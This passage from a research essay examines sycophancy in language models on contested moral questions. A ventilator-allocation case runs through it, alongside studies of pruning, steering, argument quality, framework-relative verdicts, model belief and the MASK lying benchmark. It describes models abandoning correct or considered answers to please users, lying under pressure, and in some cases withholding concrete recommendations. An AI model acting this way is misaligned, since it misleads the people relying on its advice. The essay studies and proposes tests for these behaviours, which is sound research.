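| User asserts a wrong answer | 5.59 → 3.63 | 16.37 → 9.42 |
| Credible source asserts a wrong answer | 6.49 → 3.88 | 24.97 → 15.91 |
| User asserts the right answer | 5.91 → 2.95 | 19.06 → 13.29 |
| Credible source asserts the right answer | 6.14 → 2.86 | 24.86 → 18.72 |

In Llama, pruning removed 53% of the response to a correct credible source but only 35% of the response to a mistaken user. Pruning worked better in Qwen, where it removed 25% and 42% respectively. Most likely, a single process in these models raises the probability of whatever answer the context asserts, and the source only changes the size of the effect. Anything that weakens this process would therefore weaken useful corrections along with deference.

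When Shapira and colleagues selected 1,000 weights using credible sources instead of users, about a third matched their original selection (38.8% in Llama and 30.2% in Qwen). Repeating the original selection with different examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, and selecting weights for factual recall gave about 1%. Deference to users therefore seems to depend partly on weights that aren't involved in responding to credible sources, and a better intervention might remove only those weights.

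Pruning hardly affected how often the models reversed a moral judgement about a personal quarrel under pressure from the user (33% to 28% in Llama, and 54% to 52% in Qwen). This is the most important result for contested claims, because the models may yield on moral questions for different reasons than on science questions. So we should be careful about assuming that the trade-off, or a cure for factual sycophancy, would carry over to moral questions.

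### Whether the trade-off is unavoidable

Other interventions have similar drawbacks. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to keep correct answers when a user disagreed without evidence. After this training, Llama 3.1 8B abandoned correct answers on a fact-checking dataset 32.9 percentage points less often, but it also became 53.7 points less likely to correct a wrong answer after reading a reference note containing the evidence.

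Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, found the same kind of damage from steering, which adds a fixed adjustment to a model's internal activity as it runs. The model agreed with false statements 93% of the time when the prompt was casual but only 5% when it was neutral. Steering against agreement reduced the model's acceptance of true statements by 3% under the casual prompt and by 30% under the neutral one, where there had been almost no sycophancy to remove.

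Ma and colleagues trained models both to resist pressure and to accept evidence, using examples of each together. Both behaviours improved in nine of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. The worst results came from Qwen3 8B, which had yielded least before this training.

Giving a model more room to think also helps. In Lee (2026), *Room to Reconsider*, four small open models answered a multiple-choice question and were then told, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" This challenge gives the model a chance to look again but no information about the answer. With a reply of at most 96 tokens (about 70 words), Qwen3 4B abandoned 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones. With up to 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% and corrected 43.2%. After the challenge, its overall accuracy fell by 1.3 points with the shorter limit and rose by 5.7 points with the longer one.

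Lee gives a simple rule for when a challenge does more good than harm. If a model is right a share *a* of the time, abandons right answers at a rate *k* and corrects wrong ones at a rate *c*, its accuracy changes by

(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

This is positive when *a* is below *c* / (*c* + *k*). With the longer replies, that threshold is about 76% for Qwen3 4B, which started at 66% and so gains from being challenged. The same tendency to reconsider would hurt a model that was already right 90% of the time.

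These results suggest that the close link Shapira and colleagues found in frontier models between resisting users and ignoring good sources may come partly from their prompts, which told models to return only an option letter. The trade-off was most severe when Lee steered Qwen3 4B while forcing it to answer immediately. Abandoned answers fell from 6.1% to zero, but corrections fell from 13.8% to 1.5%. None of these studies ran the same comparison on frontier models with full replies. Longer replies may help less with disagreements about values, which reasoning alone can't settle.

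### Does the content of an argument do the work?

So far, most of the claims that moved models came with no real argument. *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2026) tested five open models on 30 disputed questions about history, politics and religion, such as whether the creation of the Federal Reserve was bad for the United States. The models answered each question 50 times with and without three to seven short factual arguments for one side.

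When the arguments appeared in a single paragraph, the share of questions on which Llama 3.3 70B usually answered yes, in agreement with the arguments, rose from 10.0% to 43.3%. For GPT-OSS-120B, the share rose from 13.3% to 60.0%. To check whether the content was responsible, Cisneros-Velarde replaced the arguments with those from another question of the same class, such as another political one. Agreement fell to 6.7% for Llama and 20.0% for GPT-OSS, close to the starting levels. He concludes that the content of the arguments explains the effect better than sycophancy does.

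The swap shows that these two models weren't just responding to the presence of a paragraph of arguments, but it can't rule out sycophancy. A list of reasons why the Federal Reserve was a bad idea is evidence of which answer the prompt's writer probably favours on that question, whereas a list of reasons against NATO is not. A purely deferential model would therefore also change its answer when given relevant arguments and keep it when given irrelevant ones.

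The conclusion doesn't hold for every model either. When Mistral 7B had to say whether it agreed or disagreed, it agreed on 3.3% of questions without arguments and 56.7% with a paragraph of relevant ones. Agreement fell when the arguments came from a different class of question, but not when they came from another question in the same class. Gemma 3 4B showed the same pattern on these questions. Something other than the specific reasons changed these two models' answers, perhaps just a run of one-sided claims on a broadly similar subject.

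A better control would keep the arguments relevant but make them weaker. If a bad argument against the Federal Reserve moves a model as much as a good one, the model is responding to the side the argument takes rather than its merits. Cisneros-Velarde varied only relevance. He also left out topics with a strong moral component because factual arguments for them are hard to find, so the study is of limited use for cases like the ventilator.

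### Where Bayes' rule stops helping

Bayes' rule works well for the ventilator forecast because the forecast is about what will happen. Certain hospital records are more likely if reallocation saves lives than if it doesn't, so both halves of the likelihood ratio are meaningful even if nobody knows the exact numbers. Shapira and colleagues accept that these numbers are usually unknown in ordinary conversation, and treat the rule as an ideal for judging updates rather than a description of how models work.

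The rule is harder to apply to an argument that contains no new facts. Cameron and colleagues, for example, point out that leaving the ventilator in place also withholds it from somebody, which adds nothing to the facts of the case. An ideal Bayesian reasoner would already have noticed every consequence of what it knew, so the argument would not change its view. Real people and models miss some consequences, and they can reasonably change their minds when somebody points these out. We can extend the rule to such arguments by treating the existence of a good argument as evidence, as the worked example did, but then the likelihood ratio is little more than a guess about how often false claims attract good arguments.

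The rule fails when the user says "judge by the number of lives saved". To calculate a likelihood ratio, we would need to know how probable this standard is if the hospital is morally permitted to move the ventilator and how probable it is if not. But the standard is a proposal about how to decide the question, not an event that the moral facts make more or less likely. We could treat the user's support for it as testimony, just as we treat a doctor's opinion as evidence of a diagnosis. That would require some idea of how often such users are right about moral standards, and there is no agreed record to check.

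Atwell and colleagues run into this problem in their moral task. To get the likelihood in Anna's case, they ask the model to suppose that skipping the wedding is moral and then ask how probable it is that she supports three children. This question barely makes sense, on the grounds that people who are justified in missing a wedding probably have pressing obligations more often than those who are not. It would not make sense in that way if we replaced the three children with the principle that family comes before friends, but a model would still produce a number and the formula would still turn it into a verdict.

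A change of standard can be rational, but Bayes' rule can't be used to judge whether the resulting change of verdict was too large. A model could assign probabilities to rival standards and average the verdicts they produce, but a user's proposal to switch standards would still not determine how those probabilities should change.

### Tests that do not need a likelihood ratio

For contested claims, researchers can instead check what a model's revisions depend on. If the model revises for good reasons, its revisions should depend on the quality of an argument, regardless of which side the argument supports or who presents it.

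Sensitivity to quality is the most important of these, but there is little evidence for it. Tennant and colleagues found that relevant considerations moved models while irrelevant remarks did not, but this again tests relevance. Kim and Khashabi had Gemini 2.5 Flash score the reasoning in 319 of the disagreements in their study on a 25-point scale. When a model gave in to a rebuttal, the rebuttal scored on average 0.89 points higher than the original answer, which is a very small difference in the right direction. Kaur used a more promising source, a public collection of about 30,000 arguments on 71 debatable propositions, with quality ratings from crowd workers. Raters often dislike arguments for conclusions they reject, so a researcher should use arguments that people on both sides rate similarly. A researcher could also weaken a good argument, for example by removing a step that the conclusion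 needs, while keeping the length and tone the same.

Log odds are better than percentage points for testing whether a model gives equal weight to equally strong arguments on opposite sides. Suppose a model assigns a claim a probability of 0.30, then reads an argument in favour with a likelihood ratio of 3. Its probability should rise by 26 points, to 0.56. An equally strong argument against the claim should lower it from 0.30 by only 17.5 points, to 0.125. Both shifts are about 1.1 in log odds. A researcher who compares raw percentages, or counts flips, may therefore report a political bias when the difference comes only from the model's starting point. Log odds are useful here even when nobody knows the correct shift, because the test only compares the sizes of the two shifts.

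*Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) keeps the claim fixed, varies the user's attitude to it, and measures how far a model's expressed support follows that attitude. In one version of the test, scores on 36 political propositions ranged from +12 for Claude Opus 4.6 to +95 for Grok 4.1 Fast, with Claude Fable 5 at +18. The scores on moral propositions are too erratic to use because they rest on only four propositions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored −94 on those four and +71 overall.

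Warranted revision should not depend on who is speaking, but models depart from this requirement in different directions. *BASIL* found that models gave a user's belief extra weight. Ma and colleagues found that models gave written evidence less weight when it was phrased as a belief. When the same content began with "I think" instead of appearing as a reference note, Llama 3.1 8B corrected 53.9% of its wrong answers, compared with 60.7% for the note, and Qwen3 8B corrected 40.0%, compared with 53.7%. Nikeghbal and colleagues found that models gave more weight to an argument when told it was their own. Only the first of these is deference to the user, but in all three the source changed the effect of the same content.

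A model should sometimes consider who is making a claim, since an intensive care doctor's survival figures deserve more trust than a stranger's. A fair test would therefore give the same established facts in every prompt and vary only whether the user endorses the argument, rejects it or expresses no view.

Models can satisfy some of these requirements for bad reasons. A model that never changes its verdict treats both sides equally and ignores the speaker, and one that always gives in also treats both sides equally. Researchers therefore need to vary the argument's quality, the side it supports and the user's endorsement of it in the same experiment. For the ventilator, they could use a sound and a damaged argument for moving it, a sound and a damaged argument for leaving it, and three user attitudes toward each argument. This gives 12 conditions, each run many times in fresh sessions. A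 stubborn model would give much the same verdict in all 12. A deferential one would follow the user's attitude and barely distinguish the sound arguments from the damaged ones. If a model changed its verdict for sound arguments on either side but not for damaged ones, even when the user rejected the argument, deference would be a poor explanation of its revisions.

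## Verdicts that are relative to a framework

Bayes' rule can't judge a change of standard, but perhaps the model needs no excuse for changing its answer. It may have answered two questions, one about what doctors owe a patient they are already treating and one about how to save the most lives. This defence of the reversal has three premises:

1. A verdict on an evaluative claim holds only by some standard.
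2. The user supplied a standard, and it differs from the one behind the model's first verdict.
3. Verdicts by different standards do not contradict each other.

If all three are true, the model did not contradict itself. Each premise has a modest reading that is hard to deny, but those readings don't justify a plain "yes".

### The ventilator by two standards

The user's standard is to maximise the expected number of survivors. If the hospital moves the ventilator, the new patient has a 70% chance and the first patient will presumably die, so the expected number is 0.7. If the hospital leaves it, the number is 0.2 plus the new patient's chance of surviving without one. More generally, moving the ventilator saves more lives on average when

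0.7 + *r* > 0.2 + *q*

where *r* is the first patient's chance after losing the ventilator and *q* is the new patient's chance without getting it. If *r* is zero, moving it is better as long as *q* is below 0.5. The new patient will probably die without a ventilator, so *q* is below 0.5 and the verdict is yes whatever the exact figure.

The rival standard is the first patient's established claim. In one version, a hospital may not reassign a treatment while the patient receiving it still needs it and could benefit from it. The first patient has a 20% chance, so the verdict is no, regardless of the new patient's 70% chance. The table compares the two standards using other numbers, assuming that either patient would die without the machine.

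| First patient's chance with the ventilator | New patient's chance with it | May the hospital move it, by expected lives saved? | By the first patient's claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | Yes | No |
| 20% | 25% | Yes | No |
| 70% | 20% | No | No |
| 0% | 70% | Yes | Yes |

The third row is useful for testing models. Suppose a user obviously wants the hospital to move the ventilator and tells the model to go by lives saved. A model that applies that standard to these numbers should advise against moving it.

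"Lives saved" also needs interpretation. Suikkanen's *Subjectivism, Relativism and Contextualism* describes a puzzle by Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane in which ten miners are all in one of two flooding shafts, and nobody knows which. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, blocking the wrong one saves none, and blocking neither saves nine. If both shafts are equally likely, blocking one saves five on average, so the sensible choice is to block neither. But ranking the options by how many people they actually save always puts blocking the right shaft first, even though nobody knows which one that is. The user with the ventilator presumably means expected lives too, but could also mean years of life, or lives over the whole pandemic, and a model that answers at once has chosen one of these readings for the user.

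### Objections to the premises

The case for the first premise often starts from disagreement. LibreTexts' *Foundations for Moral Relativism* observes that people live by incompatible moral norms and that nobody has ever shown one set of norms to be valid for everyone. It grants that these observations don't prove that there is no universally valid morality. An opponent can also explain much of the variety without relativism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relativism* notes that a few very general norms could lead to different local rules when people apply them in different circumstances or with different factual beliefs.

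A defender of the model can retreat to the weaker premise that anyone who reasons to a verdict relies on some standard, even if only one standard is correct. This premise is plausible and allows that the model's two verdicts came from two standards, but it doesn't show that both verdicts are true.

The second premise assumes that a standard produced the model's first verdict. The model said that doctors should not abandon care they have begun, but it may have produced that reason to fit an answer it would have given anyway. Changing the numbers in the table and asking again in fresh sessions would test this. If the first verdict came from the first patient's established claim, the model should still answer no when the new patient's chance rises to 95%, and should switch to yes when the first patient's chance falls to zero.

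Critics can also object that proposing a standard gives nobody a reason to adopt it. The model can, however, work out what a standard implies without adopting it, much as a lawyer can explain another country's law without endorsing it. But this makes the second verdict a report about the user's standard.

The footbridge case raises an objection to the third premise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, utilitarians and Kantians agree that pushing the man to save five others is right by the utilitarian standard and wrong by the Kantian one. If rightness were always relative to a standard, they would have nothing left to argue about. Yet they still seem to disagree about what a person on that bridge should do.

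### From "by this standard, yes" to "yes"

Two statements about the ventilator are clearly compatible: by expected lives saved, the hospital may move it, and by the first patient's claim, it may not. But the model didn't say either of these. It said "no" and then "yes". To reach a plain "yes", it needs an argument like this:

1. If the hospital should go by expected lives saved, it may move the ventilator.
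2. The hospital should go by expected lives saved.
3. So the hospital may move the ventilator.

The arithmetic supports the first line. The second line is the contested moral claim, which the user only asserted. So a model that answers with a plain "yes" has either left out the words "by your standard" or accepted that claim. If it left the words out, it has not contradicted itself, but its answer is misleading because a hospital manager would take it as advice. If it accepted the claim, its verdict on how hospitals should decide has changed and now conflicts with its first answer. That change may be reasonable, but it needs a justification, and the point that different standards give different verdicts is not one.

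In *Relativism about Morality*, Boghossian makes a similar point against moral relativism in general. He compares the claim that educating girls is right according to his own moral code with the claim that it is wrong according to the Taliban's. Everyone can accept both, whatever they think about educating girls, because both only describe the codes. He contrasts this with physics, where Einstein showed that distant events are simultaneous only relative to a frame of reference. A claim about simultaneity within a frame is still about the events, while a claim about what is right according to a moral code is about the code. Similarly, a manager who learns what each standard implies for the ventilator still has to decide what to do with it.

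A model could arrive at the second line in better ways. In what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, people test a principle against their judgements about other cases and adjust whichever they are less sure of. "Judge by lives saved" fits those judgements in some cases, such as sending the only ambulance to the crash with more victims. But without restrictions, it would also let a surgeon kill a healthy person and use the organs to save several others, which almost everybody rejects. A model that reasoned this way would probably accept only a narrower standard, perhaps for allocating scarce equipment. It would then have to explain why a patient's claim to a machine is weaker than a person's claim to their own organs. A reply that immediately says "yes" to the user's sentence contains none of this reasoning.

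A change in circumstances could also justify a new verdict. Boghossian accepts that what we ought to do often depends on circumstances. A driver ought to help a stranded motorist on an empty road at night, but a driver in a hurry may go on if plenty of other people can help. A model could hold that the first patient's claim comes first in ordinary times and the number of lives saved comes first in an emergency. But the original question already described a pandemic and a shortage of ventilators, so a change in circumstances does not explain the reversal.

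### Contextualism, relativism about truth and better standards

Philosophers disagree about whether two plain verdicts can both be right. Contextualists hold that moral words refer to different properties in different contexts, somewhat as "here" refers to different places. Suikkanen gives the example of Peter, a utilitarian, and Julia, who judges actions by what a fully virtuous person would do. When Peter says that eating meat is wrong, he means that it fails to maximise happiness, while Julia uses the same words to mean that a fully virtuous person would not do it. If moral language works like this, the model's "no" and "yes" could both be true without any added conditions.

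In the simplest versions of contextualism, the speaker's own standard fixes the meaning. A standard proposed by the user would then not change what the model's "yes" meant unless the model adopted it. The defence of the plain "yes" therefore needs a more flexible version, in which any standard prominent in the conversation can fix the meaning.

The usual objection to contextualism is that it implies people talk past one another when they seem to disagree. If contextualism were true, the user could sensibly tell the model, "You were right that the hospital may not move the ventilator, but it may." Many contextualists reply that people who talk about different properties can still have conflicting attitudes, since one is motivated to do something and the other to prevent it. This reply is harder to apply to a language model because it assumes that moral verdicts come with motivation.

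Relativists about truth hold that a sentence's truth can vary while its meaning stays fixed. MacFarlane (2005), in *Making Sense of Relative Truth*, calls a sentence assessment-sensitive if its truth can depend on the assessor's context as well as the speaker's. In *Relativism* (2011), he imagines that he said fish sticks were tasty when he was ten and now finds them disgusting. A contextualist would say he need not retract the childhood remark, because it was true by the tastes he had then. A relativist would say he must retract it, because it is false by the tastes he has now, even though he broke no rule in saying it.

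This kind of relativism helps the model less than contextualism does, because the model could never accept both plain answers as true at once. If the model has adopted the standard of lives saved, its earlier "no" is false by that standard, and the model should withdraw it. If a user shows it the transcript the next day, when it is back to its default standard, it should call the "yes" mistaken.

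The theory is also disputed. Marques, in *Relative Correctness*, argues that assessment-sensitive truth would not bind rational and earnest speakers, while *Relativism and Retraction* defends relativism about cases such as a child's former liking for licorice. Even if the theory works for taste in food, it may not extend to moral questions such as those about ventilators. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Ralph Wedgwood's argument that moral disagreements, unlike those about taste, can involve inexcusable irrationality, at least if we can know moral principles by reasoning alone.

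On a non-relativist view, some standards are better than others, and at most one of the model's plain answers is right. Boghossian argues that anyone who makes moral judgements is committed to at least some absolute moral facts. Some relativists also limit which standards are acceptable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Wong and David Velleman accept a variety of moral frameworks but hold that the conditions for human flourishing constrain all of them. On either view, the model still has to judge whether a user's standard is a good one for allocating ventilators.

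One can recognise a careful answer without resolving this dispute. A model could reply that, by the standard of lives saved, the hospital may move the ventilator, but that it still thinks the first patient's claim matters more. The user then knows which standard leads to which verdict and what the model recommends.

### Telling relative reasoning from compliance

A model that goes along with users might also write "by that standard, yes". Researchers therefore need tests that distinguish such a model from one that reasons relative to a standard.

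The easiest test is whether the model states the condition at all, for example with the phrase "within your framework". A model may pass because it has learned the phrase as a way of agreeing without committing itself, or fail because it omits a condition the user has just stated. Researchers running this test should count replies with the phrase separately from plain agreement, which Yang and colleagues did not do.

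Checking whether the model applies the opposite framework just as faithfully reveals more. The researcher should vary what the user wants separately from the standard the user supplies. One user could want the ventilator moved but ask the model to judge by the first patient's claim, and another could want it left in place but ask the model to judge by lives saved. A model that reasons from the standard will disappoint both users, while a compliant one will tend to give each the answer they want. Swapping the two patients' chances of survival has a similar effect without changing the standard.

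A model could still pass by applying whatever standard it receives. To detect this, the researcher can supply a bad standard, such as giving the ventilator to the patient whose family will pay more. The model should be able to work out what the standard implies and also object to it. The researcher should choose a standard that would be rejected both by people who want to save the most lives and by people who support the first patient's claim, so that the test doesn't just reward models that share the researcher's views. A blanket refusal to discuss the standard shouldn't count as an objection, since it may only reflect safety training.

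The researcher can also ask for an all-things-considered answer: "Leaving aside the standard I gave you, may the hospital move the ventilator?" If the earlier "yes" was only relative to the user's standard, the model should now give the same answer whichever standard it has just applied. The answer should also match the model's verdicts in fresh sessions, apart from random variation. If the answer changes with the standard, the model is treating a conditional verdict as unconditional. The user should state the standard without arguing for it, because a good argument could reasonably change the model's overall view. The researcher should report refusals separately.

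### Evidence from named ethical theories

Most of the evidence concerns whether models can reason by a named theory at all. *MoReBench* (2025) includes a set of 150 scenarios, 30 for each of five theories:

- Kant's ethics of duty
- Bentham's utilitarianism
- Aristotle's virtue ethics
- Scanlon's contractualism, which asks what principles nobody could reasonably reject
- Gauthier's contractarianism, which asks what rules self-interested people would agree to

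Experts in moral philosophy wrote criteria for good reasoning strictly within the assigned theory and weighted them by importance. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, then judged which criteria each response met.

The tested models, all from 2025 or earlier, averaged 65.9% on Kant's theory, 64.8% on Bentham's, 58.0% on Aristotle's and 56.7% on Gauthier's. These gaps matter for the test with opposite frameworks because a model that applies one standard well and another badly may be showing a lack of skill rather than sycophancy. The problem looks small in the ventilator case, since Kant's and Bentham's theories are the closest matches to its two standards and their averages differ by only about one point. It would be larger if a user asked what a virtuous doctor would do. Scores on Aristotle's virtue ethics ranged from 27.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 74.7% for Qwen3 235B.

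Some of that range may come from the method. The main results come from grading the reasoning a model writes before its reply, and for closed models such as Gemini this is usually only a generated summary. Each theory also seems to have its own 30 scenarios, so the differences between theories could reflect harder cases or stricter criteria. A low score on one theory therefore doesn't prove that the model reasons badly by it. The scores also don't measure whether a model's verdict on the same scenario would change under a different theory.

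The method could still be useful for that purpose. On 30 cases from the main benchmark, experts wrote high-quality reasoning for each of two opposing conclusions. The two sets of reasoning scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, a difference that was not statistically significant. Criteria like these can apparently grade reasoning without favouring a particular verdict, so researchers could use them to check whether a model argues as carefully from the first patient's claim as from the number of lives saved.

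A model can name an ethical theory much more easily than it can reason by it. In *Where Paths Split*, Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026) gave three small, older open models an everyday quarrel and had them continue the words "From a" with "utilitarianism" or "deontology" and a justification. For comparison with their own method, they told two of the models, Llama 2 and Vicuna, how much weight to give each theory. When one theory had all the weight, both models chose its name over the other's with a probability of at least 99.9%. A model can therefore pass the test of stating its condition just by following an instruction.

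Yuan and colleagues' own method changes the model's internal activity instead of the prompt. In its simplest form, it raised Llama's average probability of choosing utilitarianism from 62% to 84%, or lowered it to 20%, depending on the direction of steering. It was less reliable for Vicuna, where steering toward utilitarianism lowered the probability from 81% to 61%. Human raters checked 100 outputs from each model and judged that the justification matched the named theory in 81% of Llama's and 85% of Vicuna's. The experiments measured which theory the models named but did not test whether their judgement of the quarrel changed.

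The automated safety judges discussed earlier are better evidence that models can follow a standard's content, since nearly all of their changed verdicts moved in the direction the new policy implied. But no user in that study wanted a particular result. There is even less evidence on whether models object to bad standards. *The Culture Within* doesn't settle this, because a model that fails to correct a false description of local customs might still object to a bad moral principle.

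Evidence on all-things-considered answers is mixed. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025) gave five classic dilemmas to models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4, and pressed them to choose if they hesitated. The models usually defended their choices when challenged. This is evidence against simple compliance, but the study is deliberately descriptive, and textbooks discuss these dilemmas at length, so the models may have been defending familiar answers. Geng and colleagues ran ten-round debates in which GPT-5 often changed its position, so the length of the challenge may also matter.

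Some models may avoid giving an overall answer. In *MoReBench*, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 often surveyed the considerations and recommended a compromise instead of concrete steps. Their reasoning met 32% and 39% of the criteria for helping someone act, compared with 68% for GPT-5. Such a model might state its conditions carefully but still not give the hospital a recommendation.

The most direct evidence on plain verdicts comes from the Brazilian experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, in which models often agreed with both a supporter and an opponent of the same claim. But those users stated a view and pressed the model to agree. A proper test would give the model two opposing standards, without a preferred answer, and then ask for its overall verdict.

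## What it would take for a model to believe its verdict

Suppose a model passes the tests for reasoning relative to a framework. It works out what each user's standard implies and still answers that, all things considered, the hospital may not move the ventilator. Whether it also believes this depends partly on what a belief is, which philosophers disagree about. Their accounts have different implications for a model that reverses its verdict and later returns to it.

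### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert is somebody disposed to act and feel as extraverts do, whatever is happening in their brain. In the same way, people who believe that plaid dungarees are hideous tend to call them hideous, refuse to wear them and think less of a friend's taste for buying them. Schwitzgebel thinks that conscious experience is also part of belief, so nobody can say whether models fully believe anything without knowing whether they are conscious. To set that question aside, he defines belief\* (with an asterisk), which requires only the right behaviour and inferences. A language model has the belief\* that P if:

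- it consistently affirms P when asked about it
- it often affirms P when P bears on another question
- it rarely denies P or claims not to know
- it usually draws the obvious conclusions from P and its other beliefs\*
- these dispositions are fairly stable unless new evidence against P appears

The last condition matters most in the ventilator case. If the instruction to "judge by lives saved" counts as something like evidence, the model could have held the belief\* and still given up its "no". If it doesn't, the reversal counts against the model having held the belief\*, and counts more heavily the less it took to change the answer.

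The model's dispositions stay the same throughout. It answers "no" when asked without context and "yes" when given that standard, so its return to "no" is part of the same pattern. The remaining question is whether the whole pattern resembles that of a person who believes the hospital may not move the machine. Such a person might change their answer after a good argument, but probably not after a single sentence.

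Schwitzgebel judged that the models of early 2025 did not generally meet his conditions. When asked whether waffles are better than eggs, ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes chose waffles, sometimes eggs, and sometimes neither. He did find models stable enough for belief\* on widely known facts, such as the capital of France.

### Belief as a state that aims at truth

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, look for belief in a system's internal states. They grant that some of a model's states represent the world, but point out that not every such state is a belief. A belief is defective if it is false, but someone who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant makes no mistake if they aren't one.

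During pretraining, a model's states only have to help predict text, and a false representation can do that as well as a true one. Hofweber and colleagues therefore argue that pretrained models generally have no beliefs. If post-training rewards truthful answers, accurate representation can become part of the states' function, and the states can become beliefs.

Post-training probably does not give models beliefs about contested claims. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that human raters can only reward what they take to be true, and raters would disagree about the ventilator case. Neutrality training also rewards models for declining to answer. A model could therefore acquire beliefs about capital cities from its training without acquiring any about ventilators.

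Hofweber and colleagues also define how strongly a model believes a proposition *p*:

cr(*p*) = as(*p*) / [as(*p*) + ds(*p*)]

Here as(*p*) is the total probability of answers that assent to "Is it the case that *p*?", and ds(*p*) is the total probability of answers that dissent. Suppose a model is asked whether the hospital may move the ventilator, and it assents 8% of the time, dissents 72% and evades the question in the remaining 20%. Its credence is 0.08/0.80, or 0.10. If, after the user's appeal to lives saved, it assents 60% of the time and dissents 15%, its credence is 0.60/0.75, or 0.80.

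The formula leaves out evasive answers, so it is unreliable for models trained to be neutral. A model that assents 2% of the time, dissents 1% and declines to take a view the other 97% would still have a credence of 0.67.

If a model's states aim at truth, its credences should obey the laws of probability. Suppose its credence is 0.7 that it is permissible for the hospital to move the machine and 0.5 that it isn't. These should add up to 1. A standard measure of inaccuracy adds the squared distances between credences and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. If moving the machine is permissible, the model scores 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34, and if it isn't, 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 would score 0.32 and 0.72, which are lower in both cases. So the model could be more accurate whether or not moving the machine is permissible, provided that there is a moral truth about it.

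This requirement applies to credences held at the same time, so a credence of 0.10 before the user's reply doesn't conflict with one of 0.80 after it. Hofweber and colleagues think that norms for changing beliefs over time do not yet apply to language models, because it is unclear what counts as evidence for a model. On their account, the reversal and return are neither rational nor irrational, but the model's credences should be coherent at each point. After its "yes", for example, the model should give a credence of 0.20 to the claim that the hospital may not move the machine.

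Atwell and colleagues and Shapira and colleagues both treat statements in the prompt as evidence. That view is open to dispute, but if it is right, the reversal needs a justification.

### Belief as part of a role

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that a chatbot doesn't literally have beliefs but can play characters that do. They compare it to an improvising performer rather than an actor with a script, because its character isn't fixed in advance. At each point, many characters are compatible with the conversation so far, and each new reply rules some of them out.

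They illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A person who agrees to think of an object chooses one and sticks to it. A chatbot only produces answers that fit its previous ones. If the player gives up and regenerates the final reply several times, the chatbot will sometimes name different objects, all consistent with the earlier answers, so it can't have chosen one at the start. (It could if it wrote the object down in hidden notes, which many current models' reasoning would allow.)

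On this account, the model first plays someone who thinks doctors should not abandon care they have begun. The user's reply makes the model more likely to play a different character, who decides by counting lives, and a new session brings back the first, so neither character has changed its mind. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, reaches a related conclusion without treating everything the model says as performance. He argues that users interact with "quasi-agents", virtual entities that have quasi-beliefs and are tied to the memory of one conversation. If so, the "yes" and the later "no" come from two entities that disagree.

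The role-play account is hard to refute because some character would fit almost any sequence of answers. Specifying the character makes the account's predictions firmer. If the user's reply brought in a new character, other things should have changed along with the verdict, such as the model's tone or its views on unrelated moral questions. If only its view of ventilators and closely related cases changed, it would be simpler to conclude that the same character changed its mind.

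Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about models without post-training, and they say it is unclear how post-training affects their account. If post-training has fixed the model on the Assistant character, an Assistant that gives the same verdict in thousands of separate sessions is more like a person with a settled opinion than like the player in 20 questions who answers without having chosen an object.

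### Testing for belief from the outside

*The MASK Benchmark*, by Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), measures lying, so it includes a practical test for belief, since a model can only lie about a matter on which it has a belief. The researchers ask a model the same neutral question three times. For yes-or-no propositions, they also ask two indirect questions whose answers should be consistent with the direct ones. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief and don't count anything it says on the matter as a lie. Larger models passed these checks more often.

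A model whose answers vary can pass this check fairly easily. A model that gives one answer 80% of the time will give three matching answers in 52% of cases (0.8³ + 0.2³), although the indirect questions may catch some of these. More repetitions and more questions about related cases would help.

Ren and colleagues restrict MASK to verifiable facts and exclude widely debated claims. They also avoid pressure that might change what a model believes, such as a claim that new evidence has appeared. Both restrictions matter for the ventilator case. MASK would score a model that answers "no" to neutral questions and "yes" to the user as lying, but the user may have persuaded it.

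One of their additional experiments could help separate the two. After GPT-4o answered under pressure, the researchers removed the pressure and asked it about that answer. In 83.6% of cases, its replies agreed with the benchmark on whether it had lied. A researcher could similarly ask a model that has just said "yes" whether that was its own view or an answer given for the user's purposes. The model might defer to the user in this reply too, so the question should not hint at which reply is preferred.

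A belief should also affect what else a model accepts. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, tested this with sets of three statements, such as "Birds have wings", "A blackbird is a bird" and "Blackbirds have wings". They checked whether a model that accepted the first two also accepted the third. The models, all now superseded, varied in how coherent they were. Claude Instant 1.2 was the most coherent, and instruction-tuned Mistral models were about as coherent as their pretrained counterparts. Hofweber and colleagues would expect the norm of coherence to apply only after the right kind of training. The Mistral result is weak evidence against them, because instruction tuning need not reward truthfulness.

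Ward and colleagues note that question-answering gives only a narrow view of belief, but it could still show whether a reversal extends beyond a single answer. For example, a model that first answers "no" might accept that doctors may not withdraw treatment a patient still needs, and that moving the ventilator would withdraw it. These premises imply its "no", so if it later answers "yes", it should reject the principle or make an exception to it. A model that keeps both premises unchanged and still answers "yes" has changed its reply without revising the views behind it.

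Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) distinguish political bias from a political worldview in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*. A model has a political bias if it reliably takes the same side on a statement however the researcher words the question. It has a political worldview only if its reliable answers also form a consistent pattern, within a policy issue or across issues.

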